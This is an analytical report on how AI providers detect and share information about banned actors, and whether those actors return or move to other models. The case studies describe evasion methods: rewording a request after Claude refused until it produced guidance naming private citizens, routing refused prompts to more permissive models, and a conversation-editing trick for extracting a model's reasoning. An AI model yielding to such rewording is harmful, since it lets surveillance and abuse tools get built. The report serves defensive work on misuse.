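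The match depended on the actor using one address for two purposes. It was also weak evidence by itself, because criminals can forge a sender's address or send phishing from a hacked mailbox, and in either case the address would lead to a victim. OpenAI had other reasons to connect the accounts with known hackers. The operators wrote code that resembled known malware, and they were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party.

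OpenAI did not say whether the address prompted its investigation or turned up later. If it came first, the case is good evidence that sharing addresses can uncover actors a provider would otherwise miss. If investigators had already found the accounts, the address only helped identify who ran them. It isn't public whether the address was among the indicators OpenAI later shared with its partners.

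### Comparing lists without revealing them

Suppose Anthropic has the email addresses of 1,000 banned actors, and OpenAI wants to know whether any of them are its customers. If Anthropic sends the list, OpenAI learns about many people who have never used ChatGPT. If OpenAI sends its customer list instead, it reveals the email addresses of millions of people to find a few banned ones. Privacy law is one reason to avoid both.

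A simple alternative is hashing. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string, but there is no practical way to calculate the text from the string. The comparison works as follows:

1. The companies choose a hash function and a standard way of writing addresses, because a difference of one character changes the whole result.
2. Anthropic hashes the 1,000 addresses and sends the results to OpenAI.
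3. OpenAI hashes its customers' addresses in the same way.
4. Where two hashes are equal, OpenAI knows that the customer is on Anthropic's list.

OpenAI can't reverse the remaining hashes, but it can hash guesses and look for matches. An American phone number has ten digits, so there are at most 10 billion. A computer that calculates a billion hashes per second could try them all in ten seconds and recover every American number on the list. IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. Email addresses are harder to guess, but a company could hash every address it already knows from other sources. Mixing a secret key into the hash keeps outsiders from guessing, but it doesn't stop the two companies, because both need the key to make the comparison.

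Private set intersection solves this problem. It is a family of methods that let two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. One well-known version uses two secret numbers:

1. Both companies convert each email address into a number by the same public method.
2. OpenAI raises each customer's number to the power of its own secret number and sends the results to Anthropic.
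3. Anthropic raises those results to the power of a different secret number and returns them in the same order. It also raises the numbers on its own list to that power and sends them along.
4. OpenAI raises the numbers from Anthropic's list to the power of its own secret. Both companies' entries have now gone through both secrets, and OpenAI looks for equal results.

This works because the order in which the two companies apply their secrets makes no difference. Suppose an address converts to 5, OpenAI's secret is 4 and Anthropic's is 3. OpenAI's customer entry becomes 5⁴ = 625, which Anthropic turns into 625³ = 244,140,625. Anthropic's list entry becomes 5³ = 125, which OpenAI turns into 125⁴ = 244,140,625. Anyone could work out secrets this small, so real systems use enormous numbers and a type of arithmetic in which nobody has a practical way to recover the secrets.

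At the end, OpenAI knows which of its customers are on the list and how long the list is. Anthropic knows how many entries OpenAI compared, but not whose they were or which ones matched. OpenAI can't test guesses on its own computers because it doesn't have Anthropic's secret. It could still cheat by adding guessed addresses to its customer list, so the companies would need to limit or audit what each side enters. With 100 million customers and 32 bytes per entry, OpenAI would send about 3.2 gigabytes, which is manageable.

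The method also extends to larger groups. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) concerns organisations that want to find attackers who appear in several of their networks. "Over-threshold" means participants learn only about entries that appear on at least a chosen number of lists. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum could, for example, reveal only the addresses that at least three of them had banned independently. This would reduce the damage from one company's mistake, but it would also hide any actor whom only one member had caught, including most actors who have just moved to a second provider.

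Basic private set intersection also finds only exact matches, so it would miss an actor who registers with a slightly different address. *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026) proposes private blocklist checks that can find similar items as well.

Similarity matters particularly for prompts because two people rarely word a request in exactly the same way. *BinaryShield* (2025) describes a method for AI services that can't show each other their users' text. When a service detects a likely prompt injection (an instruction meant to hijack a model), it removes personal data, converts the prompt into a string of ones and zeros, and flips some of them at random. Another service can then count the positions at which this string differs from one of its own. The strings 10110010 and 10110110 differ in one position out of eight, which would suggest similar prompts. The random flips make it hard to reconstruct the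 original text, but more flips make the matching less accurate. Each service adds the flips before sharing the string, so the services don't need to trust a central organisation with the raw data.

A match of this kind shows that two services received similar attacks, but not that one person sent both, because hundreds of people may copy the same jailbreak from a forum.

It is not publicly known whether any AI provider uses these techniques to compare banned accounts. They would protect people who are not on a list, but they can't correct a list that contains the wrong people.

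### Why most matches can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false matches when its targets are rare. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to actors on another company's list. It checks whether each account has used a network linked to one of those actors. The check catches 80% of the listed actors' accounts, or 800, and wrongly flags 0.01% of the others, or about 10,000.

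The provider finds 800 of the 1,000 accounts. But it also wrongly matches 0.01% of the 99,999,000 innocent accounts, which is about 10,000, so only about 7% of its roughly 10,800 matches are right.

Suppose the provider also compares payment details, and that this check catches 80% of the listed actors' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. By itself, the payment check would be almost useless, because it would flag about a million innocent accounts. Applied to the 10,800 network matches, it keeps 640 of the 800 true ones and only about 100 of the 10,000 false ones. The share of matches that are correct rises from 7% to 86%, but the provider now misses 360 of the listed actors' accounts, up from 200.

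This improvement depends on the two checks being independent, so that an innocent person who fails one is no more likely than anyone else to fail the other. But customers of the same reseller may share both a network and a payment card. If half of the false network matches were also false payment matches for this reason, the two checks would leave about 5,000 false matches, and only 11% of the remaining matches would be correct.

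| Check (invented figures) | Listed actors' accounts found | Other accounts flagged | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 800 | About 10,000 | 7% |
| Network and payment, independent | 640 | About 100 | 86% |
| Network and payment, often shared through a reseller | 640 | About 5,000 | 11% |
| Exact email address | 200 | About 10 | 95% |

The last row assumes that only 20% of the listed actors' accounts use an email address from the list, and that the check wrongly flags one in 10 million other accounts, for instance because an actor hijacked someone's mailbox. The provider finds far fewer accounts, but nearly all of its matches are right. It can therefore recognise a careless actor who keeps the same email address with much less risk of flagging the wrong person than if it had only a shared network to go on.

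The results also depend on how many listed actors have moved to the second provider, which the provider can't know in advance. If they held only 100 accounts there, the network check would find 80 of them but still flag about 10,000 unrelated accounts, so fewer than 1% of the matches would be correct.

Human reviewers can sort true matches from false ones. At ten minutes each, 10,800 matches would take 1,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person, which a large provider could easily afford. It is harder to get the evidence reviewers need of what an account has been doing. There may be very little if the account is new or the provider doesn't keep its chats.

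### What identity checks add

A passport is a better identifier than anything a provider normally collects, because it lasts for years, belongs to one person and is much harder to replace than an email address. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking some business customers for government-issued ID. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that these customers needed the ID to access OpenAI's advanced models, and that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

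The current rule, set out in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, is stricter. Individuals can verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to blocked access. They must photograph their physical identity document and may also have to take a selfie. OpenAI may ask a business for a registration number and official documents, and may check them against business or tax records.

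The strictest checks apply to OpenAI's programme for security researchers, Trusted Access for Cyber, whose members can use capabilities that ordinary accounts can't. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants go through a government ID check and further identity checks. Since 1 September 2026, they have also had to log in with a passkey tied to a physical device, which makes it harder for someone else to use a verified account. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* tells members who have trouble with access to check their identity-verification status and security keys.

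Most users never face these checks. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company asks for identification only occasionally outside such programmes. An API customer who fails verification keeps their existing access. Checking identity mainly within these programmes is a sensible way to protect the most dangerous capabilities, but it does little to identify the many actors who only want translations, phishing emails or ordinary code.

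Anthropic also checks some users but not others. Since 8 July 2026, its privacy policy has allowed it to request identification from users of its Free, Pro and Max plans. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* notes that the change didn't apply to business subscriptions. Anthropic has a separate process for verifying organisations. It says in *Identity verification on Claude* that the checks are limited to a few uses and that it may also request them during routine reviews.

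An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can look at them, for example during an appeal, but doesn't keep copies. It promises not to share identity data with anyone except its fraud-prevention partners, unless the law requires it, so it could not send a banned user's passport details to OpenAI to check whether they had an account there. A verification company that worked for several AI providers might notice the same passport at two of them. But Anthropic lets its partners use the data only to support verification and fraud prevention, and it is unclear whether that includes warning another client.

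Unless providers compare documents, an identity check mainly helps each one recognise its own former customers, and only if it asks for the document again. Roman Dushkin, the founder of a Russian technology company, told Kommersant that an employee who had lost access to Claude registered a new account and carried on working. This is a single secondhand report, and nothing suggests that the employee had used Claude for anything harmful, but it shows how someone who has lost access can return when a provider checks only some accounts.

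Identity checks can also lead to bans that are weak evidence of misuse. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* describes two people who lost access to Claude after submitting Russian passports in the autumn of 2026. One of them said he lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available, and used it regularly for programming. The reasons for the bans are unclear, so another provider would learn very little from finding his passport number on a shared list.

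### When the provider can't see the end user

These comparisons all assume that the provider knows something about the person using the model, which it often doesn't when the account belongs to a reseller. Anthropic found one proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Two providers that compared records might find that they had both banned the same reseller, without learning who had sent a particular request.

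Resellers don't always hide their customers, though. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers through request metadata, the technical information that accompanies the text. Metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Investigators had many chances to find a revealing detail because these operations were very large, with more than 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek and 3.4 million for Moonshot. They would have far fewer chances with a scammer who sent 50 requests through a reseller.

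Legitimate cloud platforms also separate developers from users. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from several developers through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models for up to 30 days by default. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the traffic its automated systems flag. AWS stores this material itself and does not share it with the developers. It can ask customers to explain their activity and suspend those who don't reply or break the rules.

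A few months earlier, in June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* told customers that they could use certain models only if they agreed to let AWS share their data with the developer. Under the later terms, if OpenAI banned a hacker who then used Claude through Bedrock, Anthropic would have no chats from AWS to compare with OpenAI's warning. OpenAI would need to warn AWS, whose parent company, Amazon, belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

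Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that OpenAI may limit access to its more permissive cyber models through other companies' platforms, because it knows less there about the user and the purpose of a request. It is similarly cautious with customers that have zero-data-retention agreements.

Those agreements make it hard to recognise an actor by their behaviour. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question could come from an honest engineer. A provider that deletes the first conversation before the second begins can't connect the two. It also has nothing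 to search if another provider sends a warning the next day.

Anthropic responded by keeping more data. It introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5 in June 2026, and its *Covered Models* lists Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 among the models covered since 9 November. Anthropic can keep chats for longer if they are part of a safety investigation. Thirty days is long enough to act on a prompt private warning but too short for public threat reports, which can appear up to nine months after a ban. By then, a provider may still have the customer's account details but not the chats that would show whether the behaviour matches.

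Many business customers objected to data retention, and OpenAI and Anthropic both developed compromises. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system in which software looks for patterns across a customer's related requests, which OpenAI's staff can't read. The staff see only the category and severity of an alert, unless the customer chooses to share more. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts directly to the customer. Until Anthropic's system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models without data retention.

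These systems should help a provider notice misuse that it would otherwise miss, but they give it little to share with other providers. OpenAI could tell a competitor that an account had triggered a severe hacking alert, but it wouldn't have the prompts, code or domains that the competitor needs to recognise the same person. Anthropic designed its system with large companies, including major American banks, so the person misusing such a company's account is most likely a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen key. If a thief used a bank's key, the bank could read the thief's requests and cancel the key. The bank would then decide whether to share the evidence with Anthropic or any other provider.

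## Do banned actors come back to the same provider?

Some banned actors do come back, and Anthropic saw at least one regain access within days. A provider is more likely to recognise a user it banned itself than one banned by a competitor, because it can compare the new account with its own records of the old one. OpenAI and Anthropic have each described a few returns, but they rarely say when the old accounts closed and the new ones opened.

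### Stop News, a year later

The Russian operation Stop News, which OpenAI exposed in October 2024, ran websites posing as news outlets in Africa and the UK. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned another set of accounts, which were producing content for the same websites. OpenAI judged that the activity came from Russia and appeared to be an attempt to continue the earlier operation.

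The websites alone don't prove that the same people returned, because a client could have kept the sites and hired someone new to fill them. But the new accounts also wrote advertisements for what looked like Russian businesses, including unlicensed online gambling. This mix matched what OpenAI had found in 2024, and OpenAI considered it typical of a marketing company that sells influence operations alongside ordinary advertising.

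It is unclear how long the operators were without ChatGPT. By January 2025, about three months after the first report, one of their TikTok channels was showing an AI-generated newsreader who praised Russia, which means the operation had either resumed or never stopped. But the operators apparently made the newsreader with another company's model, so it doesn't show when they returned to ChatGPT.

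When OpenAI found the operators again, their new accounts rarely asked for images, although the original operation had produced an unusual number of them. The French agency VIGINUM also found that the operation's use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published their reports. The timing is consistent with the operators having concluded that the images were giving them away, but it doesn't prove that they did.

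Instead, they used ChatGPT more for video. Typically, they pasted in a long Russian text, asked for a video script, had it translated into French, and asked for a description and hashtags to help people find the video. In the most elaborate cases, they cut the script into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT to turn each piece into a prompt, apparently for another company's video model. A caption in one finished video had a French spelling mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, probably because someone had transcribed the caption from the audio and nobody with good French had checked it.

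The audience was small. In August 2025, the main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts appeared to have more than four retweets. The YouTube and TikTok channels with the newsreader had about 1,900 followers each. The 50 YouTube videos had around 255,000 views in total. On TikTok, views ranged from 87 to 63,300 per video, and the average video got 105 likes. OpenAI found no evidence that news outlets had cited the videos or that other people had shared them.

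Stop News's British partnerships were probably fictional, so it likely reached few people even before the 2024 ban. These poor results therefore can't be credited to the ban.

### Back within days

The quickest documented return involved a platform for life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have changed how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades the immune system. Mosquitoes transmit the virus, which can cause weeks of fever and severe pain. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute.

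Anthropic traced the request to the platform, which served dozens of researchers and disguised where their traffic came from. It banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks and informed the other AI developers affected. The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

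The platform's operator returned after a ban, but the scientists who used the platform may never have lost access. They kept reaching Claude through companies with zero-data-retention agreements, and at least some seem to have continued through accounts that the ban had missed.

After the operator returned, Claude helped edit documents about the chikungunya research, which described the changes to the virus as removing functions rather than adding them. Anthropic inferred from the documents that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal, which it hadn't known in May. It also discovered that the operator was adapting the platform so that prompts Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Anthropic's investigators learned a good deal by watching the operator come back, but the operator was getting useful work out of Claude in the meantime.

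Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the country and the research techniques, so outsiders can't check this account. Still, a company has little reason to invent a story in which its own ban fails within a week. Its report that a determined operator got back in is therefore more credible than a provider's claim to have kept one out would be.

### Companies that lose accounts but not access

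Large distillation networks may keep their access to a provider even while it bans some of their accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The proxy services they used held accounts on both Anthropic's own API and cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it. One of these networks ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, so losing a few hundred would hardly have interrupted it.

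Anthropic named all three companies again in September, along with four others. The table gives the number of exchanges it attributed to each.

| Company | February 2026 account | September 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
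| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

DeepSeek's traffic in two weeks of July was about 80 times the total that Anthropic had attributed to it in February. It is unclear how fast the traffic grew, because Anthropic didn't state what period the February total covers and may have become better at finding the accounts. The nature of the traffic had also changed. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot were secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and keeping the answers as training data. Moonshot alone relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts.

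Anthropic publicly accused three companies, yet within months it found all three using Claude or harvesting its outputs again. Neither account establishes that any of them had completely lost access in between. The closest recorded case is Alibaba, which moved to another pool of accounts, apparently very quickly, after Anthropic banned the first.

In the earlier campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. By September, Anthropic had concluded that MiniMax was running its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic suspected it was meant to collect customers' exchanges with those models.

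Anthropic expressed high confidence in these attributions, but it competes with the companies it accuses and used its February post to argue for restricting chip exports to China. A Reuters report in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) treated the claims as allegations and noted that Alibaba did not immediately respond. The February findings have the strongest outside support, as industry partners corroborated some of them from their own platforms.

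Banning accounts one at a time doesn't work well against distillers, who can still open new ones. Anthropic has tried to make these replacement accounts harder to get and less useful. It tightened checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which the networks had exploited most. With its Fable 5.1 model, it also stopped new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common trick for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning.

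### Scam centres and smaller operators

OpenAI wrote in *Scam operations* (2025) that scammers, especially large centres, "very often" respond to disruption by trying to restart while changing some of their behaviour. OpenAI's investigators have dealt with many of these networks, so their judgement deserves some weight. But they gave no figures and didn't describe any particular centre returning to ChatGPT after a ban.

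"Restart" is also ambiguous, since a centre might open new ChatGPT accounts, set up new WhatsApp groups or launch another fake investment firm. In OpenAI's one detailed example, scammers used ChatGPT to explain away the loss of their WhatsApp groups, so they were recovering from WhatsApp's ban, not OpenAI's.

A scam centre has a financial reason to try again after a ban. One centre, in Myanmar according to OpenAI, used ChatGPT to organise work schedules, assign desks and dormitory beds, and manage its accounts. An organisation like that must still house and feed its staff while it waits and earns nothing, and a new ChatGPT account costs little by comparison.

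The public learns of some returns only by chance. In September 2026, Anthropic described an account that wrote batches of 50 tweets made to look like spontaneous support for Kenya's energy minister. Anthropic found the account after OpenAI tipped it off about "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI had evidently recognised someone it had acted against before, but Anthropic mentioned this in a single sentence, without giving a date or evidence. The campaign reached nobody outside its own network, so it could easily have gone unreported.

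Other cases show only that a return is likely. Someone in northern Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 invented news stories supporting the Awami League political party. After banning the accounts, Anthropic said it expected whoever ran them to open more, and it built tools to recognise their habits. That expectation is reasonable given the earlier rotation between accounts, but Anthropic had not reported an actual return.

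### The second account in the Tumbler Ridge case

The best-known case of a banned user returning is that of the Tumbler Ridge killer, whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had banned about eight months before the shooting. The Canadian news channel CP24 (2026) reported that the killer got around the ban by having a second account. Its source is a letter from O'Leary to Canada's AI minister, in which OpenAI stated as fact that the second account existed.

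Since OpenAI found the account only after her name was public, some detail of the account presumably linked it to her. If so, OpenAI's system either hadn't compared that detail with the banned account or had nothing to compare it with. OpenAI gave the account to the police. The letter doesn't say what she used it for, so there is no public basis for claiming it helped her plan the attack.

The police already knew about the first account by then. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) includes a Royal Canadian Mounted Police statement that OpenAI had contacted the force after the shooting.

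O'Leary promised that OpenAI would strengthen its system for detecting repeat offenders and focus it on the most dangerous ones. The company would also periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence, and set up a direct contact with Canadian police. Some months earlier, it had changed its rules for telling the police. Under the new rules, OpenAI can judge that a user poses an imminent risk even if the user has not discussed a target, a method and a time with ChatGPT, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases.

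These changes are sensible, but they address separate failures. Telling the police in June 2025 might have led someone to intervene whether or not she opened another account. Better detection of repeat offenders might have given OpenAI a second chance to notice her, depending on what she typed. The letter contains no figures on how many repeat offenders the system catches, so it is hard to judge whether the system has improved since.

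### What resources and motives change

These actors had very different means, and the time they spent without access, where anything is known about it, varies accordingly.

| Actor | Resources | Reason to come back | Longest possible gap before the known return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling companies | Thousands of accounts, often through proxy services | Training data for their own models | Perhaps none |
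| Operator of the research platform | Resellers and new identities | Customers who wanted Claude | Days |
| Stop News | Probably a marketing company | Propaganda as paid work | About a year |
| Tumbler Ridge killer | One individual | Unknown | About eight months |
| Scam centres | Large staff and continuing income from victims | Fraud | Unknown |

Money mainly helps banned actors come back faster and with more accounts. A large company can have new accounts ready before it loses the old ones, so a ban takes away some accounts and perhaps a few hours. But coming back once doesn't take much money. The Bangladeshi operator managed 29 accounts alone, and an Iranian malware developer used free Claude accounts spread over 16 organisations, each with a single user.

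Criminals can also use AI services at their victims' expense. According to Anthropic, one group infected people's computers with software that stole their credentials for AI services. If a victim reset the stolen credentials, the software could collect the new ones. A provider that cancels stolen credentials may therefore keep the thief out only until the customer logs in again.

Whether banned actors try again probably depends more on their motive than on what they can afford. The operator of a platform with customers, or a firm with a propaganda contract, loses income every day it is without access. Someone who once asked for a phishing email out of curiosity may not bother to open another account. This is only a plausible guess, because providers publish cases of actors who returned but rarely follow up on those who seem to have given up.

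The number of returns is also a poor measure of danger. A spammer who comes back 50 times may do less harm than a violent person who comes back once, so OpenAI has good reason to look for the most dangerous offenders first, even if this hardly changes its overall detection rate.

### Why nobody can calculate a return rate

Dividing known returns by known bans doesn't give a reliable return rate, for reasons that would apply even if the numbers were much larger. For example, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025, and its report that month described one of them, Stop News, as having come back. That would give a return rate of about 2.5%.

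The first number is too small because it includes only the returns that OpenAI recognised and chose to publish. OpenAI found the second Tumbler Ridge account with the help of a name released in a murder investigation, and it will almost never have such a name for a scammer. The Kenyan case became public through a competitor's report. Confirmed returns are therefore a lower bound, and the true number could be far higher.

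Doubtful matches should stay out of the count of returning actors because they could inflate it. In one case, Anthropic traced a reseller's logins to proxies also used by an account farm it had already banned. The reseller may have been the same operator under a new name, or may have bought connections from the same supplier. Its account also served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who may never have been banned from anything.

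The number of bans is also a poor measure of how many actors could have come back. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. The rise could reflect more misuse, better detection or the same networks replacing their accounts more often. A single network that lost and replaced 20,000 accounts every week would add 520,000 bans in half a year.

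The share of banned accounts that are return accounts, meaning accounts opened by actors who were already banned, can be lower than the share of banned actors who come back. Suppose a provider bans 100 actors with one account each. Half of them come back once, and the provider catches and bans them all again. It has now banned 150 accounts, including 50 return accounts. Returns make up 33% of the banned accounts, although 50% of the actors came back.

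Someone banned in December 2025 had about nine months to reappear before Anthropic published its September 2026 report, while someone banned in August had a few weeks. Counting them together makes recent bans look more effective than older ones. The length of the follow-up period would also determine which cases count. A 30-day limit would include the operator of the research platform but might exclude Stop News, which could have taken up to a year to return. A provider would also have to report hackers, scammers and propagandists separately, whatever period it chose.

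Even that would leave out returns the provider missed, though it can estimate some of them. Suppose it finds 60 returns through payment records and 40 through patterns in requests, with 20 found both ways. The request patterns caught 20 of the 60 returns known from payments, or one in three. If they caught one in three of all returns, there were about 120 in total. The two methods together found 80, so about 40 are missing.

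Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many animals live in a forest from those they catch twice. It works only if being caught by one method doesn't make an actor more likely to be caught by the other, which is doubtful for banned users. A careless person may reuse a payment card and keep the same habits, while a careful one changes both. The two lists would then overlap more than if the methods caught people independently, and the estimate would be too low, mostly because it would leave out careful actors.

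## Do banned actors move to other providers or to models they run themselves?

Some banned actors later use another company's model, but no public case proves that a ban made them switch. The closest case is A2Z, an influence operation that lost access to OpenAI's models in June 2024 and whose operators also used Claude. Many other actors were already using several models when a provider banned them, so they had less need to find a new one.

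### A2Z on two companies' models

OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes a group of accounts that used OpenAI's API to write comments for fake people on X and Facebook. Many of the comments praised the government of Azerbaijan. Others presented the United Arab Emirates as a stable place to invest, criticised President Macron in French or attacked Donald Trump in the voice of an American liberal. Because the subjects had little in common, OpenAI suspected that a commercial firm ran the accounts.

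The operators relied on the models at almost every stage. They used them to invent personas and biographies, analyse other people's posts, draft replies in many languages and proofread the results. OpenAI matched about 150 social media accounts to the operation and suspected there were more.

After OpenAI cut the operators off in early June 2024, the social media accounts it had identified stopped posting. They stayed silent through the election periods in the EU, the UK and France, and some resumed in late August. A few of the new posts looked AI-written, but the text hadn't come from OpenAI's models. Within three months, the operators had probably found another model for at least some of their posts.

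In April 2025, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described a similar business, which ran more than 100 automated accounts on X and Facebook for paying clients in several countries. Claude kept the personas consistent, wrote their replies, produced prompts for image generators, and decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. According to The Hacker News (2025), the accounts supported or undermined European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests. A2Z was also interested in Europe and the Emirates.

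OpenAI linked the two operations to the same actor in October 2025, 16 months after its ban. It had shared information about A2Z with industry peers in 2024, but credited Anthropic's public report with making the connection possible. OpenAI called the case a striking illustration of how actors "can hop between models". It didn't publish the evidence for the link.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said when the operators started using Claude, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's ban drove them to it. The ban is the likely reason if they opened their first Claude account in July 2024. But if they had been using Claude since the spring, they were already using both companies' models, and the ban only ended their access to OpenAI's.

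The long silence suggests that the operators had no second model ready, because an operation with one could have switched within days. But they may have stayed quiet because they knew someone had found them, or they may have moved to social media accounts that OpenAI hadn't identified. The platforms may also have restricted some of the accounts after OpenAI shared its information.

Displacement still seems the most likely explanation, since the accounts stopped posting when their operators lost access to OpenAI's models, and some later resumed with text from another source. But the unidentified text from August 2024 may not be Claude's, because the operators could have tried one or more other models before they settled on Claude.

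It's also unclear whether the operation did better or worse after the change. A2Z's most popular X account had 222 followers, and its posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. Anthropic wrote that the later operation engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. That figure isn't comparable to A2Z's follower and reaction counts, because a bot engages with someone whenever it likes or answers their post, even if the person never notices. Anthropic found no content that went viral.

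### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

The second well-known case followed a refusal rather than a ban. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. The plan's six parts included negative comments about her, complaints to Japanese politicians from supposed foreign residents, and accusations of far-right leanings.

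ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign that had evidently gone ahead. The report covered all six parts except the one about Inner Mongolia.

OpenAI then searched for the campaign online. It found a hashtag mentioned in the status report, meaning "right-wing symbiont", on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October onwards. Many of the accounts that used it were new. None of the posts appeared to contain material from OpenAI's models.

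The user could still log in to ChatGPT throughout this period, so a ban can't have displaced the work. It's also unclear whether the user switched to another language model. The user already had a detailed plan and wanted ChatGPT to improve it, and their reports described 300 operators in one province alone, who could have finished it by hand. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so somebody probably used an image model, but OpenAI said only that the cartoons didn't seem to come from its own models.

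The user's reports also claimed that teams in the province had experimented with the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in pictures. All three are open-weight. OpenAI couldn't confirm the claim. If it is true, the police were using these models while they still had the OpenAI account, and when OpenAI later banned it, they lost a tool for editing their paperwork but their own models kept running.

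The campaign did badly. In late November, its YouTube videos had at most four views each, and its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user said that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. ChatGPT's refusal probably had little to do with the poor results, because a better plan would still have needed accounts that people followed.

How actors respond to a refusal is weak evidence of what they do after a ban, because a refused actor can ask the same model again, while a banned one needs a second account to do so. Several actors in Anthropic's September 2026 report kept asking after a refusal. A student at a Chinese police academy asked Claude to turn material into a weekly report on suppressing unrest, and Claude refused. After the student reworded the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities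 to "control". The operator of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia negotiated milder wording whenever Claude objected, and kept building the platform. Rewording a request takes minutes, so these actors had little reason to look for another provider.

### Actors who already use several models

In an October 2025 report, OpenAI said it was increasingly finding actors who seemed to use more than one company's models. The Stop News operators, for example, had prompts for other companies' video tools. The Chinese-speaking phishing group in the same report researched automation with DeepSeek and was interested in a system that would read web pages, list email targets and generate content likely to interest each one.

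This research took place before OpenAI banned the group, so the ban didn't prompt the group's interest in DeepSeek. Since OpenAI couldn't confirm that the group went ahead, the case shows at most that it was considering using DeepSeek alongside OpenAI's models and would have known where to go after a ban.

Anthropic's 2026 report contains clearer examples, in which actors gave different jobs to different models.

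| Actor | Work for Claude | Work for other models |
|---|---|---|
| Producer of fake news for rural Bangladesh | Batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts | Making the pictures, probably with another developer's model |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Running agents that scouted targets, reviewed code and checked findings | Supplying some of the findings that the agents checked |
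| Consultant to Mali's state intelligence service | Designing and programming a surveillance platform | Running inside the finished platform, on the premises |
| Operator of the research platform for life scientists | Research tasks and development of the platform | Answering prompts that Claude would refuse |

The actors' reasons differ. The Bangladeshi producer needed pictures, which Claude couldn't generate, and the operator of the research platform wanted answers to prompts that Claude refused. Anthropic had already banned the platform's accounts once when it discovered the operator's plan to send those prompts elsewhere, so the ban may have encouraged the change. But the only known motive is Claude's refusals, which would have been a problem for the operator even without a ban.

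Stolen keys can also give an actor access to several models. A Russian-speaking criminal group tricked an AI company's automated testing system into exposing the company's credentials, which included working API keys for several providers. The group switched from its own keys to the victim's as soon as it had them. It could then attack other targets at the victim's expense, and the requests appeared to come from the victim. If one provider had cancelled the stolen key, the group might still have been able to use the others.

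A banned actor's move to another model is harder to spot when the actor already uses that model. If the Bangladeshi producer reacted to Anthropic's ban by using the image model's developer for stories as well as pictures, that developer would see only an existing customer whose requests had changed.

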